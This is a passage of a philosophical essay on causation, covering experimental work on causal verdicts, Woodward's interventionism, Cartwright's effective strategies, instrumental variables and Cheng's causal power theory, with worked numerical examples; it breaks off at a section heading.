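Someone who shares this verdict knows that Smith seems to be the cause, but not which fact about Smith makes it seem so. The reason might be that Smith broke a rule, or that professors take pens less often than assistants do. Knobe and Fraser made pen-taking equally routine for both groups and concluded that the rule made the difference. Later experiments by Sytsma, Livengood and Rose suggested that people are also sensitive to what is typical for the particular person, so the rule may not be the whole explanation. Researchers can separate these factors only by varying them one at a time.

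Asking people for their reasons is a poor way to learn what shapes their judgments. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position as a reason. A philosopher may be just as wrong about why Suzy's throw seems to her to be the cause.

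Verdicts about cases are also verbal, and much causal thinking shows only in what people do. Someone may deny that the rope's not breaking caused Susan to reach the rafters and still inspect the rope before a climb, which shows that she treats its soundness as something that matters to the outcome and that she can do something about. A survey about the word "cause" would miss this, and would leave out infants and animals. Danks, Rose and Machery (2013), in *Demoralizing causation*, similarly argue that strong claims about the influence of norms on our notion of causation rest on one narrow type of data about one type of causal cognition.

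### From our concept to causal cognition

Woodward studies causal cognition instead of the concept of causation partly because the concept doesn't distinguish more invariant, or stable, causal relationships from less invariant ones. Suppose a man's sneeze startles a cat, which knocks a vase off a shelf. The sneeze plainly caused the vase to fall. But if the cat had been asleep, or a foot further along the shelf, the same sneeze would not have made the vase fall. Someone who pushes the vase off also causes it to fall, and the push would work wherever the cat was.

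The difference between a push and a sneeze matters to anyone who wants to protect vases. Keeping people from pushing vases will prevent breakages in nearly any house, while keeping them from sneezing would prevent almost none. An analyst who asks only whether each event was a cause gets the same answer for both and has no reason to look further. Hall concludes "so much the worse" for letting our concept of causation set the boundaries of the inquiry.

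In *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* (2006), Woodward claims that people tend to regard highly unstable causal claims as defective or at least nonstandard. If so, stability does affect people's verdicts about cases, and a defender of conceptual analysis might hope to build it into the definition of causation. But people hesitate more as a relationship becomes less stable, and a list of necessary and sufficient conditions can only class each case as causation or not. An analyst who instead described these degrees of hesitation, and asked what produces them and whether they are justified, would be studying causal cognition.

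### Whether the functional approach changes the subject

The best argument for conceptual analysis is that every inquiry needs a way of identifying its subject. In *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), Jackson compares metaphysicians to bounty hunters, who will not get far unless they read the description on the wanted poster. Our judgments about possible cases supply that description. Bernstein illustrates what happens without it by describing a theory on which one event causes another if and only if both occur on a Thursday. This is so far from anything we would call causation that its proponent would have changed the subject.

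Woodward has more reason than a traditional analyst to worry about how to tell which thinking is causal. He assesses ways of thinking by whether they serve our goals, but much useful thinking, such as arithmetic and map reading, is not causal. If he defines causal thinking as whatever thinking serves control, his claim that it serves control becomes true by definition. If he identifies it by ordinary verdicts, such as that falling pressure, not the barometer's needle, causes the storm, he seems to depend on the conceptual analysis he wanted to replace.

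Woodward can avoid this problem by starting from examples. People studied gold for thousands of years by starting with agreed samples, without a definition that settled every doubtful case. A researcher could likewise start with clear samples of causal thinking, such as a mechanic tracing a fault or a doctor choosing a treatment. The researcher could then discover, rather than assume by definition, that people doing these things distinguish causes from correlates and do better because of it.

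Jackson could answer that we need some grasp of causation to recognise new cases as being of the same kind as the samples. That is true, but the grasp need not extend to every case. A theory that was wrong only about Billy would still be recognisably a theory of causation, while the Thursday theory is wrong almost everywhere. Woodward's view of verdicts, as reports of one's own judgment combined with predictions that others will agree, is also enough for identifying a subject. Researchers who want to be sure that they are studying the same thing need to know that they agree about the clear cases, and they can learn this by confirming those predictions.

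The objection thus shows that a functional theory needs some ordinary verdicts, but not which ones. Kutach argues that conceptual analysts cannot say either. Jackson allows them to dismiss some common beliefs about causes as mistakes, but they have no principled way to distinguish the beliefs that identify the subject from firmly held mistakes. In practice, Kutach says, they demand a lengthy explanation from anyone who denies what most experts find obvious, but experts can share a mistake.

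### Deciding which verdicts to keep

How much an intuition about a case matters depends partly on what a theorist is trying to do. Bernstein lists six projects. A theorist may be looking for a causal relation that exists independently of minds, one that belongs to a complete physics, or one that is merely compatible with physics. Others analyse the concept of causation, look for a relation in the world that also agrees with human intuitions, or look for one that tracks moral judgments, such as those about broken promises. The objection that a theory is counterintuitive is fatal to a conceptual analysis, but someone who wants only a mind-independent relation can ignore it. Bernstein observes that many philosophers claim to be investigating what causation really is but still criticise rival theories for their counterintuitive consequences.

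Bernstein suggests more limited uses for verdicts, either to choose between theories that are equally simple and fruitful or to draw lines that a theory leaves undrawn. If I promise to water your plant but don't, and it dies, its death depends on my failure to water it and just as much on the Queen of England's. A theorist could accept both failures as causes and use people's verdicts to explain why we mention only mine. But these verdicts seem to depend on my promise, so they may not help when nobody has promised anything, as when wild grass dies because no rain fell and no traveller happened to water it.

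Woodward's project is not among the six, which Bernstein does not offer as a complete list. He wants to explain the practice of causal thinking, and people's verdicts are part of it, so he cannot ignore a widespread verdict, but he does not have to endorse it. He may find that people judge as they do because judging that way helps them, or that they would do better to judge differently.

Kutach proposes a middle way between accepting common sense about causes and ignoring it. He agrees that an inquiry has to start from ordinary beliefs, since otherwise someone could call planetary orbits "causes" and pass off a theory of orbits as a theory of causation. The next step, in what he calls empirical analysis, is to ask which observable facts make the concept worth having, and to design concepts that explain those facts as well as possible. He compares this to the study of food. We care about food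 mainly because it keeps us alive, and a nutritionist who wants to explain this will develop the concept of a nutrient. Iron is a nutrient, but nobody would call an iron bar food. Kutach doesn't think this refutes the nutritionist. He leaves it to psychologists to study separately what people are willing to call food.

The concept of causation is worth having partly because some strategies are effective, meaning that in similar circumstances an outcome occurs more often when an agent acts in one way than in another. Kutach applies this idea to a variant of the Suzy and Billy case. A slow rock is on course for a window and has a 90 per cent chance of breaking it. Someone then throws a fast rock that has only a 1 per cent chance. The fast rock breaks the window, and the slow one passes through the gap. People deny that the slow rock was a cause. To explain why throwing rocks is an effective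 way of breaking windows, however, we need only the detailed history of what happened and the chances that the laws of nature give to each kind of throw. Kutach holds that if the verdict on the slow rock adds nothing to such explanations, it is a product of our psychology, and a theory of causation in the world may disregard it.

This is a more principled way to set a verdict aside than calling it a mistake, but whether it works depends on which facts make the concept worth having. Kutach chooses effective strategies because philosophers often mention them, and would presumably treat other uses of the concept as secondary, as he does with sharing food among guests. The owner of the window has another use for the concept, since she wants to know whom to charge for the damage. Kutach might reply that we make people pay for damage to influence what they do, so this use is also a matter of effective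 strategies. But charging both throwers would discourage rock-throwing at least as well, and we would still have to explain why it seems fair to charge only one of them.

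## Manipulation and control as the goal of causal reasoning

In the 1970s TIAA-CREF, a company that insures American college teachers, wrote to the philosopher Nancy Cartwright to offer her life insurance. The company told her that its customers lived longer, on average, than customers of commercial insurers, but admitted that buying a policy would not make her live longer. In *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, Cartwright (1979) used this letter to argue that we cannot identify effective strategies from correlations alone and need causal laws as well. Non-smokers and policyholders both outlive other people, but giving up smoking is an effective strategy for living longer and buying the company's insurance is not.

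Cartwright (2009), in *How To Do Things With Causes*, explained why customers of a life insurance company for college teachers live longer. College teachers tend to have good health and healthy habits, and a policy provides neither. The company can still use the correlation to predict that its customers will die later, and so charge them less, but a customer can't use it to make her own life longer.

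Woodward regards manipulation and control as the main goal of causal reasoning. Although the goal is ours, whether a relationship serves it is a fact about the world. Cartwright's example is the French canal builders in Central America, who discovered that spraying oil on swamps checked malaria and that burying contaminated blankets did not. Both facts were true regardless of what the builders believed or wanted.

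### What counts as an intervention

The simplest way to connect causes with control is to say that if X causes Y, manipulating X is a way of changing Y. But not every manipulation of X is a good test of whether X causes Y. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, Woodward describes an experimenter who looks up the air pressure and sets a barometer's needle to match it. Storms still follow low readings, although the needle causes no storms. He also describes a drug that does nothing by itself, but the experience of receiving treatment helps patients recover. Recovery is then correlated with taking the drug even when a doctor freely decides who takes it.

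Woodward's notion of an intervention excludes such cases. Suppose that we want to know whether stained fingers cause lung cancer. A change to people's fingers is an intervention on the stains, with respect to cancer, if it meets four conditions:

1. The change alone settles whose fingers have stains. Smoking no longer makes any difference to them, because someone has scrubbed or dyed every hand.
2. The change does not affect cancer by a route that bypasses the stains. Scrubbing with a soap that itself caused cancer would break this condition.
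3. No cause that affects cancer by another route brings about the change. A doctor who scrubbed only the non-smokers would break this condition, because smoking would influence whom the doctor scrubbed.
4. Other causes of cancer stay as they were, apart from any that lie on the path from the stains to cancer. Scrubbing a town's hands in the month its factory removed its asbestos would break this condition.

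A well-run randomised experiment comes close to meeting all four conditions. Tossing a coin to decide whose hands to scrub keeps smoking from influencing the choice, and in a large group it spreads smokers about evenly between the scrubbed and the unscrubbed. But none of the conditions requires an experimenter or a human choice, so natural events can also be interventions. For example, a child inherits one of a parent's two copies of a gene largely at random, which sometimes gives geneticists a natural experiment.

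The first condition is often too demanding in practice. Frederick Eberhardt and Richard Scheines studied soft interventions, which influence X without completely controlling it. If researchers give randomly chosen people extra money, the recipients' incomes still depend on their jobs. The gift adds a source of variation that is independent of everything else affecting their incomes. The conditions about other routes and other causes still apply.

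Interventionism holds that X causes Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y or the probability of Y. X and Y are variables, meaning things that can take different values, such as how many cigarettes someone smokes.

The principle needs refining when X affects Y by several routes. Contraceptive pills can cause blood clots, but they also prevent pregnancy, which can also cause clots. If the two effects cancelled exactly, intervening only on pill-taking would not change the rate of clots, so the pill would not be what Woodward calls a total cause. It would still be a direct cause relative to a set of variables that includes pregnancy, because giving women the pill while holding pregnancy fixed would change the rate. Woodward's 2003 definitions tied every causal claim to such a set of variables. According to *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022), he dropped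 this restriction in 2008 for his most general notion of cause.

### Stained fingers and lung cancer

A hypothetical population of 10,000 people shows how much difference intervening makes. Half of them smoke. Ninety per cent of smokers have stained fingers, as do 10 per cent of non-smokers, perhaps because they work with dyes. Twenty per cent of smokers and 2 per cent of non-smokers get lung cancer, whether or not their fingers are stained.

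| Group | People | Cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers with stains | 4,500 | 900 |
| Smokers without stains | 500 | 100 |
| Non-smokers with stains | 500 | 10 |
| Non-smokers without stains | 4,500 | 90 |

Of the 5,000 people with stained fingers, 910 (18.2 per cent) get cancer, compared with 190 (3.8 per cent) of the 5,000 without stains. A doctor who knew only this might think that scrubbing off the stains would prevent most of the cancers among people who have them.

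Now suppose someone scrubs everybody's fingers clean. Of the 5,000 smokers, 1,000 still get cancer, as do 100 of the 5,000 non-smokers, so the overall rate is 11 per cent. The rate is the same if someone instead dyes everybody's fingers yellow. Intervening on the stains does not change the cancer rate, so the stains do not cause cancer. If everyone smoked, the rate would be 20 per cent, and if nobody did, it would be 2 per cent, so smoking does cause cancer.

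The figures of 18.2 and 11 per cent come from the same cancer rates, 20 per cent for smokers and 2 per cent for non-smokers, weighted differently. Among people with stains, 90 per cent smoke, so the rate is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 2 = 18.2 per cent. When someone dyes every hand, stains no longer indicate who smokes, so the weights are the shares of smokers and non-smokers in the whole population, and the rate is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 2 = 11 per cent. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes P(cancer | stains) for the probability of cancer among people observed to have stains, and P(cancer | do(stains)) for its probability if we gave everyone stains. Cartwright had proposed using the same weighting in 1979 to measure how effective a strategy is. She compared people who are alike in all the other causes of the outcome, and then averaged over the population.

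A correlation can also hide a cause, as in another of Cartwright's examples. Suppose that smoking adds two percentage points to everyone's risk of heart disease, raising it from 2 to 4 per cent for people who exercise and from 10 to 12 per cent for people who don't. If 90 per cent of smokers exercise and only 10 per cent of non-smokers do, then 4.8 per cent of smokers get heart disease, compared with 9.2 per cent of non-smokers, even though every smoker would have a lower risk if they didn't smoke.

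These figures justify Woodward's distinction between causes and correlates. An insurer who could not ask about smoking would benefit from charging people with stained fingers more. But a health department that spent its budget on soap to remove the stains would still see 1,100 cancers, while one that got everybody to avoid smoking would see 200.

### Asking which experiment a claim is about

Woodward presents interventionism as a contribution to method, and one practical benefit is that it exposes unclear causal claims. Anyone who makes a causal claim should be able to describe an experiment, possibly one that nobody could carry out, whose result the claim predicts. If they can't, or if they can describe several experiments that would have different results, the claim needs to be made more precise.

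The claim that smoking five packs of cigarettes a day causes lung cancer does not specify a comparison group, which an experiment would need. Smoking five packs a day greatly increases the risk compared with not smoking, but presumably lowers it compared with smoking ten. A claim about a cause that comes in degrees is therefore about a change from one value to another. The effect of that change may also depend on the circumstances, since the same change in smoking may matter more to someone who works with asbestos.

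"Being a woman caused her not to be hired" is unclear in a different way. One possible experiment changes what the employer believes about the applicant's sex. In 2012 Corinne Moss-Racusin and colleagues asked 127 science professors to assess the same application for a laboratory manager job, with a man's name on some copies and a woman's on others. The professors rated the man as more competent and hireable. Another experiment would change the applicant's sex from birth, and with it her schooling, experience and perhaps choice of career. The two could easily have different results, and people who disagree about discrimination may have different experiments in mind.

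Cartwright discusses a dispute about graduate admissions at Berkeley that has the same structure. The university had admitted a considerably smaller proportion of female applicants than of male ones. Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell compared applicants within each of the 85 departments and found that in most of them women did about as well as men or better. Women had tended to apply to departments that rejected most of their applicants. Cartwright asks why this should count as a defence of the university, when nobody would be impressed if the difference vanished after sorting applicants by how well they roller-skated. She answers that applying to a crowded department causes rejection and roller-skating does not.

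That is a good reason for ignoring roller-skating, but it doesn't settle whether to hold the department fixed. Cartwright also warns against holding fixed anything on the causal path from the supposed cause to the effect, and the choice of department is on that path if being a woman influences where someone applies. Describing the experiments resolves the problem. Changing the sex on the application form while leaving the department unchanged would have made little difference in most departments, which bears on whether the committees were unfair. Changing whatever led women towards the crowded departments would probably have raised the number of women admitted, which bears on whether women faced obstacles before they applied.

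Some causal questions cannot be answered by any experiment, even an imagined one. In *Mostly Harmless Econometrics* (2009), the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke consider whether children do better in first grade if they start school at seven instead of six, an example that Woodward also uses. Researchers could randomly assign each child's starting age. But if they test the children at the end of first grade, the late starters are a year older, and older children do better on tests anyway. If they test all the children at the same age instead, the early starters have had an extra year of school. A child's starting age always equals the child's present age minus the time since starting school. So nobody can change the starting age of a child still at school while keeping the other two fixed, and no experiment can separate the three effects.

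Parents can still ask whether to send their child to school this year or next, because that question is about the combined effect of starting later and being older in each grade. Researchers can also ask whether starting age affects earnings at forty, since by then everyone has left school and time in the classroom no longer rises with age.

### Instrumental variables

Researchers can often describe a clear experiment that they are not allowed to perform, such as making people smoke. An interventionist can treat the analysis of other data as an attempt to work out what that experiment would have shown. This helps explain the success of the method economists call instrumental variables.

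Suppose that Y = bX + U, where b is the amount by which Y would change if an intervention raised X by one unit, and U is everything else that affects Y. If X is smoking, for example, and people who work with asbestos smoke more, X is correlated with U, and comparing smokers with non-smokers gives the wrong value for b. An instrument is a third variable, Z, that affects X, affects Y only through X, and is uncorrelated with U.

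Covariance, written "cov", measures how far two quantities vary together. Taking the covariance of each side of the equation with Z gives:

cov(Y,Z) = b × cov(X,Z) + cov(U,Z)

The last term is zero because Z is uncorrelated with U. Dividing by cov(X,Z), which is not zero because Z affects X, gives:

b = cov(Y,Z) / cov(X,Z)

When Z has only two values, the estimated effect of X on Y is the difference Z makes to Y divided by the difference it makes to X. Suppose that a charity sends free soap to a randomly chosen half of the invented population, and the share of people with stained fingers falls from 50 to 30 per cent in that half. The cancer rate is 11 per cent in both halves. The estimated effect of stains is therefore 0 divided by 20, or zero, whereas comparing people with and without stains had suggested an effect of 14.4 percentage points. Now suppose that the charity instead offers help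 with giving up smoking, and smoking falls from 50 to 40 per cent among those who receive the offer. If those who give up acquire a non-smoker's risk, the cancer rate in that half falls from 11 to 9.2 per cent. Dividing 1.8 by 10 gives 0.18, the true difference between the risks of smokers and non-smokers.

The charity's offer is a soft intervention on smoking because it meets every condition for an intervention except control over who smoked. The method would overestimate the effect of smoking if the offer also affected cancer by a route that bypasses smoking. For example, if the charity's advisers also persuaded people to remove radon, a radioactive gas, from their homes, and this cut the cancer rate by another half a point, the estimate would be 2.3 divided by 10, which is too high.

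Real instruments raise the same worry. Angrist used the American draft lottery during the Vietnam War as an instrument for military service, and estimated in 1990 that white veterans were earning about 15 per cent less in the early 1980s than comparable men who had not served. The lottery numbers were random, but some men with unlucky numbers may have stayed in college to avoid the draft, which could have affected their earnings whether or not they served. A researcher cannot rule this out from the data on lottery numbers, service and earnings alone, and has to know something about how young men behaved.

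### Policies that are not interventions

Cartwright now thinks that her 1979 argument was badly flawed, and that Woodward, Pearl and others repeat the mistake. Her test for whether A causes R compares situations in which all the other causes of R are the same. But when we introduce A to get R, we usually change other causes too. California, for example, reduced class sizes across the whole state within a short time to improve reading scores. This required many more teachers and classrooms than were available. Poor teachers and facilities offset the benefits of smaller classes, and reading scores did not rise as the state had hoped. Cartwright concludes that causal laws are "not an especially good guide to effective strategy".

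A defender of interventionism can accept Cartwright's account of California without accepting this conclusion. The policy was not an intervention on class size, because it also changed the quality of teaching. To foresee the result, the state needed to know that smaller classes help, that good teachers help, and that there were not enough good teachers. The first two are causal claims of the kind that experiments establish. Knowing only that schools with small classes had good scores would have helped even less. But Cartwright is right that a single true causal claim does not make a strategy effective, and that the experiment that best tests a claim is seldom the action a government takes. She also argues that acting on a causal law can destroy it, which would be a problem even for someone who knew all the relevant causes.

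### Is the principle circular?

Interventionism explains causation in terms of interventions, but it defines interventions in causal terms. An intervention on X causes a change in X, does not cause Y by a route that bypasses X, and does not share certain causes with Y. Michael Strevens, a philosopher of science at New York University, was among the critics who raised this objection to *Making Things Happen*. To find out whether X causes Y, we need an intervention on X. To know that something is an intervention on X, we must already know that it causes X, which by the same principle requires an intervention on the intervention, and so on without end. Baumgartner, in *Interdefining Causation and Intervention*, argues that methods founded on Woodward's 2003 theory therefore could not uncover a causal structure in a finite number of steps.

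Strandin (2020), in *Taking Control*, also finds the circle vicious, and adds that it leaves the definition too weak to determine what causation is. To see how that could happen, suppose a man insists that stained fingers cause cancer. When scrubbing them clean doesn't lower the cancer rate, he replies that soap also causes cancer, by just enough to cancel the benefit of clean fingers. If he were right about the soap, scrubbing would not be an intervention on the stains, so the definition does not rule out his claim. We can test his claim about soap by giving it to people whose fingers are already clean, but he can then invent another cause to explain away the result.

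Woodward accepts that the principle does not reduce causation to anything else, but he denies that it is viciously circular. To decide whether scrubbing is an intervention on the stains with respect to cancer, we need to know what scrubbing does to fingers and whether soap is harmful, but not whether stains cause cancer. We can therefore combine some causal knowledge with the observation that the cancer rate did not change to learn something new about causes. Woodward points out that experimenters do this all the time, which would be hard to understand if every experiment presupposed its own result.

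This reply depends on the wording of the definition. Pearl defines an intervention on X as a change that replaces whatever previously determined X and leaves every other causal mechanism undisturbed. If those mechanisms include the one connecting X to Y, we would have to know about that connection before we could recognise an intervention. A similar difficulty affects the use of causal models. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, note that a model's predictions about interventions apply to real outcomes only once we have determined which actions count as which interventions. If a researcher accepts an action as an intervention on a treatment only when patients respond as the model predicts, no action could refute the model. Woodward's four conditions avoid this circularity because they concern only the other routes to Y and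 the other causes of Y.

Woodward also replies that a principle can be informative without being a reduction. His principle is meant to specify what someone who claims that X causes Y is committed to and what an investigator is trying to find out. It also has consequences that conflict with other theories, which an empty principle could not have. If a gardener fails to water a plant and it dies, the principle implies that the failure was a cause of its death, because an intervention on the watering would have saved the plant. Process theories imply that it was not, just as Dowe's implies that Bond did not strictly cause Blofeld's survival.

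In making this reply, Woodward has to accept that a person with no causal notions could not acquire them from the principle. An investigator who starts with correlations and no causal assumptions could not use it to reach causal conclusions either, so the first causal knowledge has to come from somewhere else, perhaps from a baby's early experience of moving things. The principle also leaves open what in the world makes it true that an intervention would change Y, which critics regard as a missing metaphysics. Finally, Woodward has to accept that the man with the soap theory is not contradicting the definition of a cause, though he can still object that the man needs a new and unsupported causal claim after every experiment.

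These concessions do not affect the argument about soap budgets, which requires only that people can tell interventions from other changes well enough to do better than they would with correlations alone. They are a bigger problem for anyone who wanted a definition of causation. Strandin therefore keeps the part of Woodward's theory that says when a change under intervention is sufficient to show causation, but treats it as a theory of how we learn about causes by acting rather than of what causation is.

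To remove the circularity, Alexander Reutlinger and Luke Glynn suggest replacing interventions with the small miracles that Lewis used in comparing possible worlds. On Reutlinger's version, X causes Y if Y would have been different had a miracle given X a different value. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account*, Woodward doubts that anyone could tell where to put the miracles without relying on causal information.

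### Prediction, description and explanation

Besides control, people want other things from type-level causal claims, most obviously prediction. For prediction, a correlate is often as good as a cause. The insurer in the invented population can set its prices by stained fingers for as long as the correlation lasts. Causal knowledge helps with prediction mainly when conditions change. If smokers start to wear gloves, for example, clean hands will no longer be a sign of low risk. A forecaster who knows that smoking produces both the stains and the cancer can anticipate this, while one who knows only the correlation will discover it when the insurance claims come in.

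Another possible goal is to describe the world compactly. Causal claims have no special advantage here. Consider two hypotheses about smoking (X), stains (Y) and cancer (Z), where U, V and W stand for unmeasured influences:

- First hypothesis: Y = aX + U and Z = bX + cY + V.
- Second hypothesis: Y = aX + U and Z = dX + W.

If d = b + ac and W = cU + V, the two pairs of equations have exactly the same solutions, so any measurements of X, Y and Z fit both equally well. But the first pair implies that scrubbing people's fingers would change the cancer rate, and the second implies that it would not. The health department therefore needs to know which pair is right, while someone who only wants to summarise the measurements does not, and might choose the second because it is shorter.

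Explanation is a more serious rival, since scientists explain many things they have no wish to change. Woodward treats the two goals as closely connected. He holds that a good explanation shows how the outcome would have been different if other things had been different, which is also what we would need to know to change it. This fits one of Cartwright's examples, in which she sprays the poison oak in her garden with a weedkiller that kills 90 per cent of plants. The spraying explains why most of the plants died but not why some survived, although both outcomes followed it. Spraying is likewise a way to kill poison oak but not to help it survive.

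Cartwright nevertheless thinks that different criteria matter for different causal claims, and that it is a mistake to give one criterion priority over all the others, such as whether a continuous process connects cause and effect. Woodward agrees that interventionism relies on a single criterion, but he thinks this would be a fault only if another criterion conflicted with it in realistic cases and led to a clearly better judgment. He says that Cartwright has not produced an uncontroversial case of this kind. His reply puts the burden of proof on the critic, which seems reasonable for claims such as "smoking causes cancer", but less clearly so for claims about particular events, where people may also want to assign responsibility.

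### Causes nobody could manipulate

The moon's gravity causes the tides, but nobody can change it. If causal thinking is for control, it may seem odd that we apply it to the moon. The interventionist principle may also seem to give the wrong answer, since it requires a possible intervention and perhaps no physical process could be one. Anything massive enough to move the moon would exert its own pull on the oceans, and so would affect the tides independently of the moon.

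Woodward replies that an intervention can be possible in the relevant sense even if the laws of nature rule it out. Newton's theory of gravity lets us calculate what the tides would be if the moon were farther away and nothing else had changed. We therefore have a definite, well-supported answer about what the intervention would do, and that is enough to make the causal claim true. The same reasoning covers other causes that humans cannot manipulate, such as the movements of continental plates. Peter Menzies and Huw Price found these cases harder to accommodate because they defined causes in terms of free human action.

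A more permissive approach would let us imagine X taking any value, whether or not the change makes sense. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woodward gives the example of one variable with the values "kitten" and "lizard" and another with the values "warm-blooded" and "cold-blooded". Changing the first in an equation relating them changes the second, so on this approach being a kitten would cause an animal to be warm-blooded. But we have no idea what it would be to turn a lizard into a kitten while leaving everything else alone. For the same reason, some statisticians doubt that being a raven causes a bird to be black. They would replace the claim with one about the genes and chemical pathways that produce the pigment, which researchers know how to alter.

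A less fanciful example comes from physics. Physicists can prepare two particles so that measurements of their spin always give opposite results, however far apart the particles are. The results depend on each other by law, so the permissive approach would count one as a cause of the other. But physicists cannot control which result they get on one side, and they have proved that nobody could use the link to send a signal to the other. Most physicists deny that either result causes the other, although philosophers still dispute this. A principle that requires a genuinely possible intervention is compatible with the physicists' view.

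In *The Logical Form of Interventionism*, Baumgartner finds two accounts in Woodward of what is wrong with a causal claim when no intervention is possible. In 2003, Woodward treated the possibility of an intervention as necessary for causation, so the claim was false. By 2008, he treated it as necessary for the claim to have a clear meaning, so the claim was neither true nor false. Baumgartner tests both accounts on the claim that every variable causes itself. Nobody can intervene on a variable with respect to itself, because no change to it could leave it unchanged. The 2003 account correctly makes the claim false, while the 2008 account makes it meaningless, though most philosophers think it is meaningful and false.

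The later version deals better with claims that people dispute. One example is the claim that being a woman causes someone not to be hired. Calling it false merely because nobody can specify the intervention would suggest that employers treat men and women alike. It is more helpful to reply that the claim could mean several things and ask which experiment the speaker has in mind.

Even if Woodward is right about what makes it true that the moon causes the tides, the goal of control does not by itself explain why we are interested in that claim. A sailor who wants to know when the harbour will be deep enough needs only a tide table. Part of the explanation may be that if we applied causal thinking only to things we could control, we would have to change its scope whenever our abilities changed. We also think causally about the moon because we want to understand the tides, and someone who holds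 that control is the main goal of causal thinking has to admit that it is not our goal here.

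## How people reason about causes and how they ought to

People who want to prevent storms or cancers ought to distinguish causes from correlates. Psychologists need experiments to find out whether they do. Woodward thinks that research on how people ought to reason and research on how they do reason help each other. A theory of good inference suggests what to test, such as whether people who have moved a barometer's needle themselves still expect a storm. Experiments also reveal habits of reasoning that no theory recommends, and theorists can then ask whether those habits serve a goal. Woodward's example on The Brains Blog is Patricia Cheng's causal power theory, which implies that some judgments psychologists had dismissed as irrational were correct.

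### Causal power

Suppose in one clinic no untreated patients have headaches, but 25 per cent of those who take medicine A do. In another clinic, 50 per cent of untreated patients have headaches, and 75 per cent of those who take medicine B do. Doctors in both clinics chose at random who took the medicine. How strongly does each medicine cause headaches?

One answer is the difference between the two rates, P(e|c) - P(e|not-c), where c is the candidate cause and e is the effect. The difference is 0.25 for both medicines. In *Causal Mechanism and Probability*, Glymour and Cheng say that psychologists most often used this difference as the standard for assessing causal judgments.

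Cheng (1997), in *From Covariation to Causation*, proposed that people instead try to estimate a cause's power, the probability that it produces its effect when it is present. Nobody can observe this power directly, since a patient who takes medicine B and has a headache might have had one anyway. Ichien and Cheng (2021), in *Revisiting Hume in the 21st century*, argue that causal power is unobservable even in Michotte's displays of moving shapes, where viewers seem simply to see one shape launch another. In one of Michotte's variations, the second shape was already moving to and fro before the first one reached it. From contact onwards the display was the same as in the original, but viewers no longer saw a launch, presumably because the second shape's motion now had another possible explanation.

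Cheng's formula for power follows from four assumptions, which for a medicine that may produce headaches are:

1. The medicine produces a headache with probability p in anyone who takes it. Other causes produce headaches in a share w of patients, and nothing else affects headaches.
2. The medicine and the other causes work independently, so the medicine is as likely to produce a headache in someone who would have had one anyway as in someone who would not.
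3. The power of each cause does not depend on how often the causes occur.
4. The other causes are equally common among people who take the medicine and people who don't, so there is no confounding.

Without the medicine, only the other causes are at work:

P(e|not-c) = w

With the medicine, a headache occurs if the medicine produces it, the other causes produce it, or both do. Adding p and w counts the patients in whom both produce it twice, so we subtract their share, which is p × w because the causes work independently:

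P(e|c) = p + w - pw

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives:

P(e|c) - P(e|not-c) = p - pw = p(1 - w)

Dividing by 1 - w, and replacing w with P(e|not-c), gives the power:

p = [P(e|c) - P(e|not-c)] / [1 - P(e|not-c)]

The power of medicine A is 0.25 / (1 - 0), or 0.25, and the power of medicine B is 0.25 / (1 - 0.5), or 0.5. Out of 100 patients who take medicine B, 50 would have had headaches anyway, so any effect on them is invisible. The medicine gave headaches to 25 of the other 50, which is half of the patients in whom it could show an effect.

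The two measures also give different predictions about new patients. If the doctors in the first clinic gave their patients medicine B, its power implies that half of them would get headaches, while the simple difference implies that a quarter would. The simple difference also cannot stay the same in every clinic, because where 90 per cent of patients already have headaches, no medicine can add another 25 percentage points. Anyone who measures strength by the difference therefore has to say, before medicine B has been tried in such a clinic, that it works differently there.

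To show what this could mean for public health, Glymour and Cheng imagine a population heavily exposed to asbestos, in which 90 per cent of non-smokers and 95 per cent of smokers get lung cancer. A tobacco company could announce that smoking adds only five percentage points to the risk. But the power of smoking is 0.05 / 0.1, or 0.5, so it would give cancer to half the smokers in a population with no other causes of the disease.

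Cheng derives a similar formula for causes that prevent an effect. It divides the reduction in the effect's probability by P(e|not-c), because only people who would otherwise have had the effect can benefit. A drug that cuts the number of headaches among eight patients from eight to six has a preventive power of 0.25. A drug that cuts it from four to two has a power of 0.5, though the simple difference is the same.

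### Judgments that once looked irrational

Many psychologists have explained causal judgment as association, the kind of learning that leads a dog to expect food when it hears a bell. In Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner's 1972 model, each cue has a strength. After every trial, the learner adjusts the strengths of the cues that were present, in proportion to the gap between what happened and what the learner expected from those cues. After many trials in the second clinic, the clinic would have a strength of 0.5 and the clinic together with medicine B a strength of 0.75, leaving 0.25 for the medicine. The basic version of the model therefore ends up at the simple difference.

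People's judgments differ from this in several ways. When two causes raise the rate of an effect by the same amount, people tend to rate the cause with the higher starting rate as stronger, as if they preferred 0.5 to 0.25 for medicine B. For preventive causes, they tend to rate the one with the lower starting rate as stronger. *From Covariation to Causation* (Buehner, Cheng and Clifford, 2003) tested both patterns. In one experiment, 52 students saw records of viruses, some exposed to rays, and judged how strongly the rays caused mutations. Another 57 students judged how strongly vaccines prevented disease in rats. Each student rated 15 candidate causes from 0 to 100 after seeing 16 records for each. A more flexible version of the Rescorla-Wagner model can reproduce either pattern by letting learners adjust more after some outcomes than after others. But it then predicts that the starting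 rate affects ratings of both kinds of cause in the same direction, while the power formulas predict opposite directions. Glymour and Cheng list an earlier report of this work among the studies that found opposite directions.

People also decline to judge in some cases where the simple difference is exactly zero. Cheng once had an allergy test in which a doctor scratched her back and put a different food on each scratch. She was allergic to the scratches themselves, which gave her hives at every spot whatever the food, so the test could not show which foods she was allergic to. Judged by the simple difference, none of the foods had any effect. In the power formula, P(e|not-c) is 1, so the denominator is zero and the power is undefined. In experiments that let subjects say they were uncertain, they did so in cases like this one.

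Subjects also give more weight to what happens when the cause is present than to what happens when it is absent. Psychologists had regarded this as a bias because both rates count equally towards the simple difference, but they do not count equally towards power. If the headache rate with medicine B were 85 instead of 75 per cent, its power would rise from 0.5 to 0.7. If the rate without it were 40 instead of 50 per cent, its power would rise only to about 0.58, though both changes add ten percentage points to the difference.

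### Testing power against the simple difference

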